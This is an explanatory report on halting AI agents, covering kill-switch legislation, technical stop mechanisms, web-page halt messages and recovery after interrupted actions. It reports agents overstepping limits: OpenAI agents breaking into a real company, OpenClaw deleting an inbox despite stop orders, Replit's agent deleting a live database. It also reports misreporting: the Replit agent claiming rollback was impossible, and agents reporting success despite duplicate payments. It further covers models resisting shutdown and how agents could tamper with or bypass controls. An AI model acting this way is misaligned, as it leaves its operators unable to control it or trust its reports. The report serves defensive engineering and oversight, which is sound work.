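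The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, though the sponsors introduced it two days after the disclosure. The bill may not have covered the incident, because the definition excludes anything that happens during "structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into a real company. Lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applied once the agents had left the test environment.

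The secretary would also have to consult two other officials before issuing an order. This might be quick enough for an incident that lasts weeks, but a company would have to rely on its own trigger for a fault that does its damage in minutes.

The Senate bill leaves the decision to the developer. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, John Kennedy, asked to advance it by unanimous consent, and that Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection is partly about scope, and a bill that distinguished general-purpose models from the products built on them would partly address it.

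None of the bills has an easy route into law. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a December podcast episode in favour of the state's proposals, Wiblin says Congress doesn't yet have the votes to override a presidential veto of such rules. Any bill Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### California's executive order

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory AI kill switch was feasible (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). The order did not create a kill switch, though people often say it did. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to have one (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*,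 2026).

The resulting report recommends that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, and that state officials be given the power to order a shutdown. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, officials would use this power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

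UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model before issuing an order. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the immediate danger had passed. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the proposal would let the government act before an incident.

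The recommendations have no legal force, and California can't currently order such a shutdown. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week to help agencies prepare for newly drafted AI safety bills, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new legislature meets on 7 December only to organise itself, then breaks until 4 January. Chris Micheli, an expert on the state's legislature, said in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that he expected lawmakers to take up AI regulation in January. By then the governor will be Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

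## How a stop command takes effect

When a manager at the airline orders the refund agent to stop, the order has to reach something that can interrupt the agent. It can go to the model, the harness, the operating system or one of the services the agent depends on. Each option stops some of the agent's activity and leaves the rest running.

| Where the stop acts | What ceases | What can continue | How long it takes |
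|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Whatever the model then chooses to stop | Everything, if the model carries on | Until the model next reads its prompt, with no guarantee after that |
| Cancellation in the harness | New tool calls in that run | Calls already sent, separate sub-agents, scheduled jobs | Usually a second or less, or until the current call returns |
| Ending the process | The harness, and any programs that end with it | Programs that run separately, remote work, automatic restarts | Almost no time if forced, longer if the program may tidy up first |
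| Blocking calls at a gateway | Tool calls that pass through the gateway | Local actions, and calls by other routes | From the next call, once every gateway has the new rule |
| Revoking credentials | New uses of the revoked key | Open sessions, and tokens issued earlier | About 5 seconds to 23 minutes in tests on Google's keys |
| Cutting the network | Traffic to and from the machine | Programs on the machine, and work that other companies have accepted | Usually seconds, though some firewalls leave open connections alone |
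| Refusing model requests | The choice of new actions | Tool calls and programs that are already running | From the next request |

Only the times for credentials come from measurements. The others follow from how each mechanism works, and they vary between systems.

### A message to the model

The easiest way to stop an agent is to type an instruction into the chat. The harness includes the instruction in the prompt the next time it calls the model. If the agent is in the middle of a tool call, such as a script that deletes a thousand files, the model doesn't receive the instruction until the script ends. Even then, the instruction is only more text in a long prompt, and the model can respond with another tool call.

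In February 2026, stop commands failed for Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their e-mail and other accounts, on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she said so. The agent started deleting the e-mail anyway. She twice told it to stop, in different words, but it kept going. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post on X: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the Mac mini and end the agent's processes there.

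Compaction probably removed Yue's first instruction. When a prompt gets close to the model's length limit, the harness replaces older parts with a summary that may leave things out. Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where this didn't happen, before giving it her much larger real one. She called this a rookie mistake.

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent didn't obey Yue's two orders to stop, because they were new messages. The model may have received them and carried on, or the harness may not have delivered them until the run ended. Yue couldn't have told from her phone which had happened.

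OpenClaw did have a more reliable command. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue the software itself recognises a message containing only the word "stop". The harness can act on that message without waiting for the model. A message's wording can therefore determine whether the harness or the model handles it. Someone watching their e-mail disappear is unlikely to think about wording, and a separate stop button would avoid the problem.

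Afterwards, the agent said it would add her instruction to its permanent rules. OpenClaw keeps such rules in a file that survives compaction, so the agent is less likely to lose them, but they still work only if the model follows them. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) points out that in some tests, models have kept working despite instructions to allow a shutdown.

### Halt messages in web pages

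A website owner who sees somebody else's agent harvesting customers' details can't reach the agent's harness, so the only option is to put a message on the page for the agent to read. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tests whether this works, using a benchmark called KillBench.

Researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 malicious prompts, each a harmful request reworded in one of ten ways that tend to get past a model's refusals. The tasks included collecting personal details, writing divisive posts and scanning a site for security holes, all on websites in a closed test environment. The second page each agent opened contained a halt message.

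There were four types of agent:

- an agent that read only text
- an agent that also used images of the pages
- an agent whose standing instructions told it to ignore halt messages in web pages
- an agent built on a model that someone had altered to remove its training to refuse harmful requests

The altered model was a version of Qwen3.5. Each of the other three types ran on four models (Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6), which made 13 combinations in all.

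The team also compared four kinds of message. The first was a direct command to halt, written by hand in the style of a prompt injection. The second was a notice citing computer misuse laws. The third came from AutoGuard, the team's own method, which used a learning program to choose the best of 100 candidate texts and favoured those that led a model to classify its task as illegitimate. The fourth was a string of characters that a program had tuned on a small model to trigger refusals.

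The halt rate leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task before seeing the message:

halt rate = H / (1 − R)

Here H is the share of all runs in which the agent stopped as soon as it saw the message, and R is the share it refused beforehand. If an agent refuses 40 of 100 prompts and stops at the message in 30 more, the halt rate is 30 out of the remaining 60, or 50%.

| Message | Average halt rate, all combinations | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
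|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Tuned string | 3.7% | 48.39% |

Halt rates varied widely across combinations of message, agent type and model. AutoGuard halted 98.11% of runs by the image-using agent on Grok-4.3, while the tuned string halted none by the agent on the altered model. Averaged over messages and agent types, GPT-5.2 halted in 46.2% of runs and Gemma 4 in 8.9%. The team ran each combination only once, so the small gap between AutoGuard and the direct command is weak evidence that one works better than the other.

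The messages worked poorly against agents whose instructions told them to ignore halt messages. AutoGuard halted 16.4% of those runs and the direct command 7.7%. This is a serious weakness, because anyone who sends out a malicious agent can add such an instruction. AutoGuard still halted 39.47% of runs by the agent whose model had its refusal training removed, but the legal notice halted only 0.16%.

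Halt rates outside the experiment would probably be lower still, because Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent saw the message unless it had already refused the task. An agent on the open web might never visit the page, or its software might drop the text before the model reads it. The team also didn't measure whether the agents that carried on did any harm.

The messages also disrupt harmless tasks, as the last column of the table shows, and this is the bigger problem for a website that wants some agents to visit. With no message, the agent on GPT-5.2 completed 78.66% of 250 harmless tasks. With any of the three messages that were effective at halting agents, it completed 22% or less. Even AutoGuard, the least disruptive of the three, prevented almost three-quarters of the tasks the agent would otherwise have finished. Lee and colleagues suggest putting messages only on sensitive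 pages, such as payment forms and bulk downloads. This would limit the disruption, but an agent making a legitimate payment would still encounter a message.

Halt messages also conflict with defences against prompt injection. A halt message in a web page is an instruction in untrusted data, so a well-defended agent should ignore it. With CaMeL, for instance, the model that plans the actions would never read it. If the airline's own agent obeyed such messages, a customer could shut it down by typing one.

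### Stopping the harness and ending its process

The harness can cancel a run regardless of what the model reads. It stops calling the model and discards any tool call it hasn't yet run. It may also cancel the tool call in progress, but sometimes this only stops the harness from waiting for an answer. For example, if the harness has already sent a refund request, the payment company may still carry it out.

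The harness itself can also malfunction. It may be stuck waiting for a tool, or code that the agent ran may have altered it. The operator then has to end the process through the operating system. On Linux and macOS, the ordinary termination signal lets a program save its work and close, but the program can delay or ignore it. A forced kill ends the program without letting it save. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, sends the ordinary signal first and, by default, forces a kill if the program is still running after 30 seconds. A harness issuing 30 wrong refunds a minute would issue 15 more if it kept working through those 30 seconds.

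Killing the harness doesn't necessarily kill the programs it has started. A script that the agent launched may keep deleting files after the harness stops, so it is safer to run the agent and everything it starts inside one container or virtual machine, a closed-off environment that the operator can shut down as a unit.

The operator also needs a way to reach the machine without going through the agent. From her phone, Yue could only chat with the agent, so she had to go to the computer. An airline whose agents run in a distant data centre would need remote access that works even when the agent doesn't respond, and the person on duty at night would need permission to use it.

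### Blocking calls at a gateway

A gateway is a server that passes on agents' calls to their tools. To stop the refund agent, the airline can set the gateway to reject all the agent's calls, or just its refund calls.

A stop command can take effect even if the model doesn't comply. A model only produces text, and an action such as a refund happens when another program acts on that text. If that program rejects the call, the refund isn't issued, even if the model misinterpreted the stop command, objected to it or never received it.

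The program has to be out of the agent's reach, though. Dobrin and Chmiel, whose company developed the safety kernel their paper describes, argue that a control inside the agent's own process is always open to tampering. If a Python agent can run code, for example, that code can replace the function that checks its calls. They set four requirements for a control that an agent can't escape:

- It runs in a separate process that the agent can't modify.
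- It sits on the only path between the agent and the action.
- It denies the action whenever the check fails or gives no answer.
- It leaves signed records that an outsider can verify.

Many systems fail the second requirement. Suppose the airline's gateway can block refunds, but the agent's machine also holds the key to the payment company's system. An agent that can run its own code could then send refunds directly. If only the gateway holds the key, and adds it to each call it allows, a block at the gateway stops every refund from that agent.

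The third requirement covers gateway failures. If calls still go through when the gateway is offline, a crash would cancel the airline's stop command. Making calls fail keeps the stop in force, but any crash then takes the airline's healthy agents out of service too. Dobrin and Chmiel choose to make calls fail. Their agent also won't start without the kernel, and it must halt consequential actions if the kernel is unreachable for longer than a set time.

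The kernel's developers tested it on their company's own autonomous system, which modifies its own components. An adversary program attempted 1,000 modifications, and the kernel refused all 704 that targeted the safety-critical core. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused all of another 300 attempts. The same team built the kernel, the system and the adversary, so an independent attacker might do better. The developers also used automated tools to prove that the kernel's decision function denies a request when a check fails. The proof covers only that function, so a real installation could still have a route that bypasses it.

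Outside enforcement therefore depends on its own assumptions. Dobrin and Chmiel assume that the operator's machines, network gates and signing keys are secure and that nobody who holds a key misuses it. Capable agents can test these assumptions, as OpenAI's did when they took control of an internal service before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Revoking credentials

An outside service uses a credential, such as an API key, to check that a request comes from somebody it should accept. Revoking the refund agent's key should stop its refunds wherever the agent is running, even if the airline has lost track of it. But the revocation takes time to reach all of a large service's servers.

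*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon) reports tests by the security company Aikido of how long Google accepts a deleted API key. In each of ten trials, Aikido's researchers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until Google had accepted none for several minutes. The shortest time from deletion to the last accepted request was nearly 8 minutes, the median about 16 and the longest nearly 23. During that time, Google accepted some requests and rejected others, and the share it accepted varied between trials. One minute after deletion, it accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another.

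| Credential | Time until it stopped working |
|---|---|
| Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes |
| Newer type of Gemini API key | About 1 minute |
| Google service-account key | About 5 seconds |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key, tested by another researcher | About 4 seconds |

The type of credential can greatly affect how many wrong refunds an agent sends after its credential is deleted. If the airline's payment company took 16 minutes to reject a deleted key, an agent paying 30 wrong refunds a minute could send up to 480 more, worth $72,000. With a delay of 5 seconds, it could send two or three. This example is only an illustration, because nobody would use a Google API key to send refunds.

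Automatic retries make a partial cut-off less useful. If each request has a chance q of reaching a server that still accepts the key, and the requests are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

When servers accept only 5% of requests, a harness that tries the same call 20 times still has a 64% chance of getting it through. The airline should therefore turn off retries as part of the stop.

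The person who deletes the key may not notice that it still works, because Google's console removes it from view and displays a message that it can no longer make requests. Leon found no way to speed up the deletion or confirm that it had finished. He recommends assuming that deleting a Google key takes 30 minutes and watching the key's traffic in the meantime. Aikido reported the delay to Google, which closed the report without planning a fix.

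The researcher who found the 4-second delay at AWS showed that it was long enough to create new credentials with a deleted key. Revoking only the original key would leave the new credentials active.

Cached credentials raise a similar problem. Many systems exchange a long-lasting key for a temporary token, which a service may accept until it expires without checking whether the key behind it is still valid. If the deleted key works for w more minutes and each token lasts L minutes, an agent could obtain a token at the last moment and use it for up to

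w + L

minutes after the deletion. With a delay of 16 minutes and tokens that last an hour, that is 76 minutes. Tokens that last five minutes would reduce it to 21. The airline can also ask whether the payment company has a way to cancel open sessions and tokens, which isn't always part of deleting a key.

### Cutting off the network and the model

Cutting a machine's network connection stops all the agent's outside calls at once, including any that bypass the gateway. It doesn't stop programs on the machine, so a script that is deleting local files will continue. Some firewall rules, however, block only new connections and leave existing ones open. The operator should keep a separate connection for management, because a complete cut would also stop the agent's logs from arriving and prevent the operator from ending its processes remotely.

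Refusing the agent's requests to the model prevents the agent from choosing new actions, but actions already under way can still finish. An agent that calls the model every few seconds will run out of instructions within seconds, but one that has launched a long script may do damage for hours without calling the model again. The airline also has to block any backup model. If it cuts off the model by deleting an API key, the delay in revoking the key applies here too. For an agent on Google's Gemini, that delay could be one minute or 23 minutes, depending on the type of key.

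In interim advice on AI agents published on 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends being able to use both methods. The advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should be able to halt an agent's activity immediately, which includes restricting its network access and its communication with the systems that run the model.

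Much of the NCSC's other advice would make an agent easier to stop. The NCSC suggests blocking network connections by default and allowing only those the agent needs, which leaves fewer to close in an emergency. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and using short-lived credentials where possible. It also advises keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model service separate, and warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent's software. It says organisations should make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent they are dealing with, so that a payment company that noticed strange refunds would know to call the airline. The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance.

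### Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and restarts

Stopping one run of an agent may leave others going, or the same agent may start again. One reason is that sub-agents with their own processes or on other machines keep running after the main agent ends. Order also matters, because a main agent that detects a missing sub-agent may start a replacement. The operator should first block new launches, then stop the main agent, and then stop everything it started. This requires an up-to-date inventory of running agents, or at least a log of which agent started which.

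Scheduled jobs can restart an agent that has completely stopped. According to thezvi's *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, timers and outside events can start an OpenClaw run, and its scheduled tasks check in every 30 minutes by default. If someone cancelled a run at 14:02 but left the program installed, the agent might be active again by 14:32. It could then resume the same work if its memory still contained the faulty instruction.

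Businesses also use software that restarts programs after a crash. This software may not be able to tell a crash from a deliberate kill, so it could restart the refund agent within seconds. Many job queues also give a job to another worker when the first one disappears without reporting that it has finished. If the airline kills an agent after it pays a refund but before it reports the payment, a second agent may receive the same case and pay again.

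To prevent all this, the airline can store the stop command outside the agent, in a record that every agent, timer and restart program has to check before starting. Like a factory's emergency stop, the record should stay in force until an authorised person clears it. The gateway should check it too, since an agent that was already running might never check it.

### The slowest route

Several layers together can be much faster than any one of them, but only if they cover every route to the harmful action. For each route, the layer that blocks it soonest determines when it closes. The whole halt takes as long as the last route to close:

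T = maxᵣ minₗ t(l, r)

Here t(l, r) is the time that layer l takes to block route r, or infinity if it can't block that route at all.

Suppose the refund agent can pay a refund either by calling the refund tool through the gateway or by running a script that contacts the payment company directly with a stored key. The gateway blocks the tool call in 1 second but doesn't affect the script. Revoking the key takes 16 minutes to block both routes, and cutting the network takes 10 seconds.

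| Layers used | Refund tool | Script | Whole halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 1 second | Never | Never |
| Gateway and key | 1 second | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Gateway, key and network | 1 second | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

Removing the stored key from the agent's machine beforehand would prevent the script from bypassing the airline's gateway, whereas a faster gateway wouldn't help. Staff who don't know about the script may see the gateway's traffic fall to zero after one second and believe that the refunds have stopped.

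### Immediate halts and safe points

A stop command can interrupt the agent immediately, or it can block new work but let the agent continue to a safe point, such as the end of the current customer's case. The second approach avoids leaving a customer with a cancelled flight and no refund, but it lets a possibly faulty agent take a few more actions.

The choice depends largely on how likely it is that the fault is real. Suppose the refund agent handles 15 customers at a time and each case takes 30 seconds, which makes 30 refunds a minute. An immediate halt interrupts 15 cases, and each costs $20 of staff time to sort out, or $300 in total. A halt at a safe point leaves no half-finished cases, but if the fault is real, the agent could pay up to 15 more wrong refunds of $150, or $2,250. If p is the chance that the fault is real, waiting for the safe point is cheaper when

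p × $2,250 < $300

Waiting is better than halting immediately when p, the probability that the fault is real, is below about 13%. Only 1 in 21 alarms from the monitor described earlier is real, so waiting is the better response to an alarm alone, and it costs the airline about $107 on average. Once a manager has confirmed the fault, halting immediately is better.

An immediate stop is better if a single action can do great harm. For example, the agent at PocketOS shouldn't be allowed to finish its current task if that task is deleting the database. The airline could combine the two approaches by blocking bulk changes and large payments immediately, while giving ordinary cases 30 seconds to finish. After that, a program outside the agent should force the halt, because a stuck agent might never reach a safe point. The harness, rather than the model, should also use the trace to decide what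 counts as a safe point, so that the halt doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

### Commercial kill switches

Several companies began selling kill switches for agents in 2026. The descriptions here are the sellers' own claims.

MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Customers can use it to stop a single request, a conversation, one running copy of an agent or, in an extreme emergency, everything under one customer account. Its hard stop blocks the agent's access to the model through all of MuleSoft's model proxies, the gateways that carry requests to models, and makes neighbouring agents reject the agent's requests. MuleSoft says this prevents the agent from getting around the stop through automatic retries or another proxy. The hard stop would presumably not affect an agent that could reach a model without going through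 a proxy, or a script that was already running.

MuleSoft also says that a single Restore command returns the agent to the exact state it was in before the stop, so a mistaken stop causes only seconds of downtime. That would make people more willing to stop an agent early. But the restored state may be out of date. During the pause, the customer may have flown or an employee may have paid the refund by hand, so the agent should check the booking again before it continues.

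CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator can terminate a running agent, prevent it from launching again on chosen machines and cut off its network access. The system records each action.

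CrowdStrike's announcement says the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning a computer such as an employee's laptop. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also describes endpoint termination as planned. Until that feature is available, an agent deleting files on a laptop may be able to continue, because those deletions don't have to pass through a gateway. The block on relaunching applies only to machines the administrator selects, so a copy on another machine could still start.

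Other products differ in what triggers a stop and what it shuts down. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions one from Trust3 AI that can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level, and one from JetStream Security that disables individual agents without disturbing other AI work.

A buyer can check such claims fairly easily. MuleSoft advises customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent that isn't in live use. The airline could make this test harder by giving a practice agent a sub-agent, a timer, a temporary token and a script that sends small refunds to a dummy payment system. Staff would then give the stop command, note when the last refund arrives, and keep watching for at least an hour in case the timer or the token restarts the refunds.

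## Unfinished and completed actions after a stop

A kill switch prevents an agent's next action but doesn't undo its earlier ones. Suppose the airline halts its refund agent when it has cancelled a customer's reservation, RES123, and is about to refund $150. The customer no longer has a flight and may or may not have the money. The airline may pay twice if it just restarts the agent, and the customer may never get the refund if nobody follows up.

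### Three possible states of the refund

| State | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent | The harness's log has no refund call | Check that the cancellation was right, then pay |
| Sent, no reply | The log has the call but no result | Find out what happened before paying again |
| Completed | The payment company's records show the refund | Record it and don't pay again |

The airline should check the cancellation because it may have stopped the agent for cancelling the wrong bookings. A customer who never asked to cancel probably needs a seat more than a refund.

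The log can prove that the harness didn't send a refund only if the harness logs each call before sending it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, follows this rule, so a call with no log entry was never sent. If there is an entry but the software can prove that sending hadn't begun, it can safely discard the entry. Otherwise the result is unknown, and a timeout or crash never counts as evidence that nothing happened. If the refund is still in one of the airline's own queues, staff have to remove it before they can treat it as unsent.

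### Checking before paying again

When a refund request gets no reply, the request may not have reached the payment company, the company may have paid but its reply was lost, or it may still be processing the refund. The natural response is to look for the refund in the company's records and pay again if it isn't there.

Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested how well this works in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, e-mail and other tasks. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, leading models told to do everything exactly once repeated an action in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in progress, the same models checked, found nothing and tried again, which caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

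Better models can't solve this by checking more carefully. A refund that never arrived looks the same as one that will go through in an hour. An agent that eventually pays again in the first case will also pay again in the second if the delay is long enough, as Li proves. Checking is safe only after

t₀ + Δ + λ

where t₀ is when the call timed out, Δ is the longest the request could still take, and λ is how long a payment takes to appear in the records. If the payment company guarantees a Δ of 10 minutes and its records lag by 2, the airline should check after 12 minutes. But few services publish such a limit.

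Waiting also uses up time that other parts of the job may need. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chooses between checking, waiting, retrying, compensating and handing over to a person. With the available evidence in their prompts, two models reached a provably safe completion in 9 of 58 simulated cases. When the planner also recommended each next step, they did so in 30 of the 58. Nearly half the cases still ended without a safe completion, even though the planner had a list of every way the services could behave, which an airline wouldn't have.

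### Request identifiers

A request identifier, or idempotency key, can make it safe to retry immediately. The harness attaches one, such as `refund-RES123`, to the refund call, and the payment company stores it with the result. If the company receives another request with the same identifier, it returns the stored result and doesn't pay again. This works even if the first request is still in progress, but only until the company deletes the identifier.

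When Li made every service accept identifiers, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 when a reply got lost. Of the tasks they could otherwise complete, the models recovered in 33% when only some services accepted identifiers and in 97% when all did.

Identifiers help less when a failure interrupts a multi-step job. Sah and colleagues tested four such jobs, including a database change and a cloud deployment. The table shows the share of otherwise achievable tasks in which the agent recovered.

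| When the failure occurred | Retry | Retry with identifiers where accepted | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the changes | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the changes, with the reply lost | 43% | 46% | 75% |

All the recoveries in the middle row came from the cloud deployment, where a check showed that the new service already existed and the agent could continue from there. In another job, a leftover lock file blocked every retry, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it.

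The harness should create the identifier, because a model might not reuse the old one. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines 143 cases in which an agent's code failed after making some of its changes. The agents wrote code to operate simulated apps, mostly shopping apps. In 30 of the cases, the agent did harm as it continued, repeating an action in 20, deleting the user's data in four and making a wrong change in six. In a small pilot with one model, identifiers that the model supplied didn't measurably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote its code.

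The harness could instead derive the identifier from the contents of the call. In 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases, this would have matched every harmful call to an earlier one. But in 30 cases it would also have matched calls that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it. The airline could avoid this by tying the identifier to the debt, here the refund owed for cancelling RES123, so that it would stay the same even if the agent wrote a new plan.

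### Restoring a saved state

If the agent has damaged files or databases that the airline controls, staff may be able to restore a copy from before the fault. But restoring the whole bookings database to 14:00 would also erase every booking that other customers made after that time. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) therefore proposes giving each task an identifier, which every system records with each change the task makes, so that an operator can reverse one agent's work without undoing another's.

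Restoring the agent's own state is riskier because it erases the agent's record of what it has done without undoing those actions. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500, crashes and is restored to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It then sends the money again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. The duplicate payment occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

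A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In the same experiments, an agent could reuse a single-use approval if the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but not if the service kept its own list of used approvals.

### All-or-nothing transactions

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the cancellation and the refund were both recorded in one database, a transaction could group them, and a stop between them would leave the booking unchanged. The airline can't use an ordinary transaction here because the payment company runs a separate system.

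*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents with a system that sits between the agent and its tools. The system runs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the job fails. It holds irreversible ones, such as e-mails, until the rest of the job is ready to become final. If the airline stopped an agent before that point, the e-mail would not have been sent. *Cordon* (2026) also holds actions back, and checks them together before releasing them, which can reveal problems that can't be seen in any single call.

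The Atomix team tested GPT-4.1 on 30 online-shop tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of the tasks and left no duplicates or other unwanted changes. The rate was 0% to 7% with six alternatives, including ordinary compensation, and 53% with a seventh, which replayed the run from a checkpoint. Atomix therefore had no clear advantage over checkpoint replay on this test. In a separate test of irreversible e-mails, Atomix blocked all 500 it should have blocked and released all 500 valid ones. This works only if someone has correctly labelled the e-mail tool as irreversible.

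The airline would still have a problem with RES123, because the agent can't reinstate a cancelled booking or reliably recover a refund. Atomix could hold both actions but would have to release them one after the other. If the cancellation succeeded and the refund failed, the customer would again have neither a flight nor the money. Atomix reports this outcome to the operator but can't prevent it.

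### Compensating actions in reverse order

When the airline can't prevent or restore a change, it needs a compensating action. For a job with several steps, the usual procedure works backwards through the log:

```
for each action in the log, newest first:
    if its result is unknown:          find out, or stop and call a person
    if it changed nothing:             skip it
    if it has no compensating action:  add it to a list for a person
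    otherwise:                         run the compensating action
        if that fails or gets no reply:  stop and call a person
```

The order of compensating actions matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If an agent books a replacement flight and then charges for a bag on it, it should refund the bag fee before it cancels the flight, while the booking still exists. Each compensating action also needs its own request identifier, since it can fail or its reply can be lost, as with any other call.

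Undoing what an agent has done isn't always right. The customer with booking RES123 wanted to cancel, so the airline should complete the cancellation by paying the refund. If the agent had cancelled the wrong booking, the airline should find the customer another seat and cover any difference in fare.

The procedure fails for effects that can't be reversed. The airline can send a correction after a mistaken e-mail, but the customer may already have acted on the first message. If the agent sends one passenger's details to another, the airline can ask the recipient to delete them but can't confirm that no copy remains. The airline can issue a new booking code if the old one leaks, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked home address.

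*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this procedure. RAC records every tool call. When one fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, RAC compensates for the completed calls in reverse order and tells the agent what it has undone. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`, or let a language model work it out.

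On simulated airline tasks, an agent succeeded 97% of the time with RAC and 82% without it. *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system that plans the whole job in advance, also reached 97% but took 76 seconds per task, compared with 50 for RAC. Runs in which the agent declined the task and left no side effects also counted as successes, and the agent with RAC fully completed 81% of the tasks.

In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no bookings behind in two of three runs, SagaLLM did so in one, and an agent without either system never did. With the more capable GPT-5.4, all three failed in every run. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that automatic compensation can fail even when every action has an obvious way to undo it.

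If RAC can't find a compensating tool, it treats the action as having no side effects. This is fine for a lookup but wrong for an e-mail, so the procedure above puts actions without a compensating tool on a list for a person. Many agents probably have no undo system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memories between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

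### The Replit database deletion

After a stop, an agent may give staff wrong answers about what it did or whether they can undo it. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells AI tools for building software, was wrong about whether its actions could be undone.

Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was using Replit's agent to build an application. During a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature wouldn't work, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data. In a post of 19 July, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had also claimed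 to have destroyed every version of the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion the next day and called it "unacceptable". He also said users could restore a backup with one click if the agent made a mistake, NDTV reports. The agent's claim contradicted Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, which lists database changes as part of a rollback. But the documentation described the development environment, and the agent had deleted live data, so Lemkin had to try a rollback to be certain whether it would work.

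Nolan writes that Lemkin thought the agent either made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options. In both cases, an operator has to check with the hosting provider. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover.

Checking that the tables contain data isn't enough either. Lemkin said the same agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Staff should compare a restored database with something the agent couldn't have changed, such as the payment company's records or a list of bookings exported the night before.

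They should also save the damaged database before trying to restore a backup. Replit now warns that restoring a backup replaces the current data, which can then be recovered only with help from the company's support staff.

### Deciding whether the agent may resume

Before anyone restarts the agent, staff should copy its log, memory and plan to a place the agent can't change. A restart may overwrite them, and staff may need them to restore the bookings.

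Staff then compare the log with the outside records. For RES123, they might find this:

| Action | Log | Outside record | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Sent, succeeded | The airline's database lists the booking as cancelled | Done |
| Refund | Sent, no reply | The payment company has no refund after 12 minutes | Not paid |
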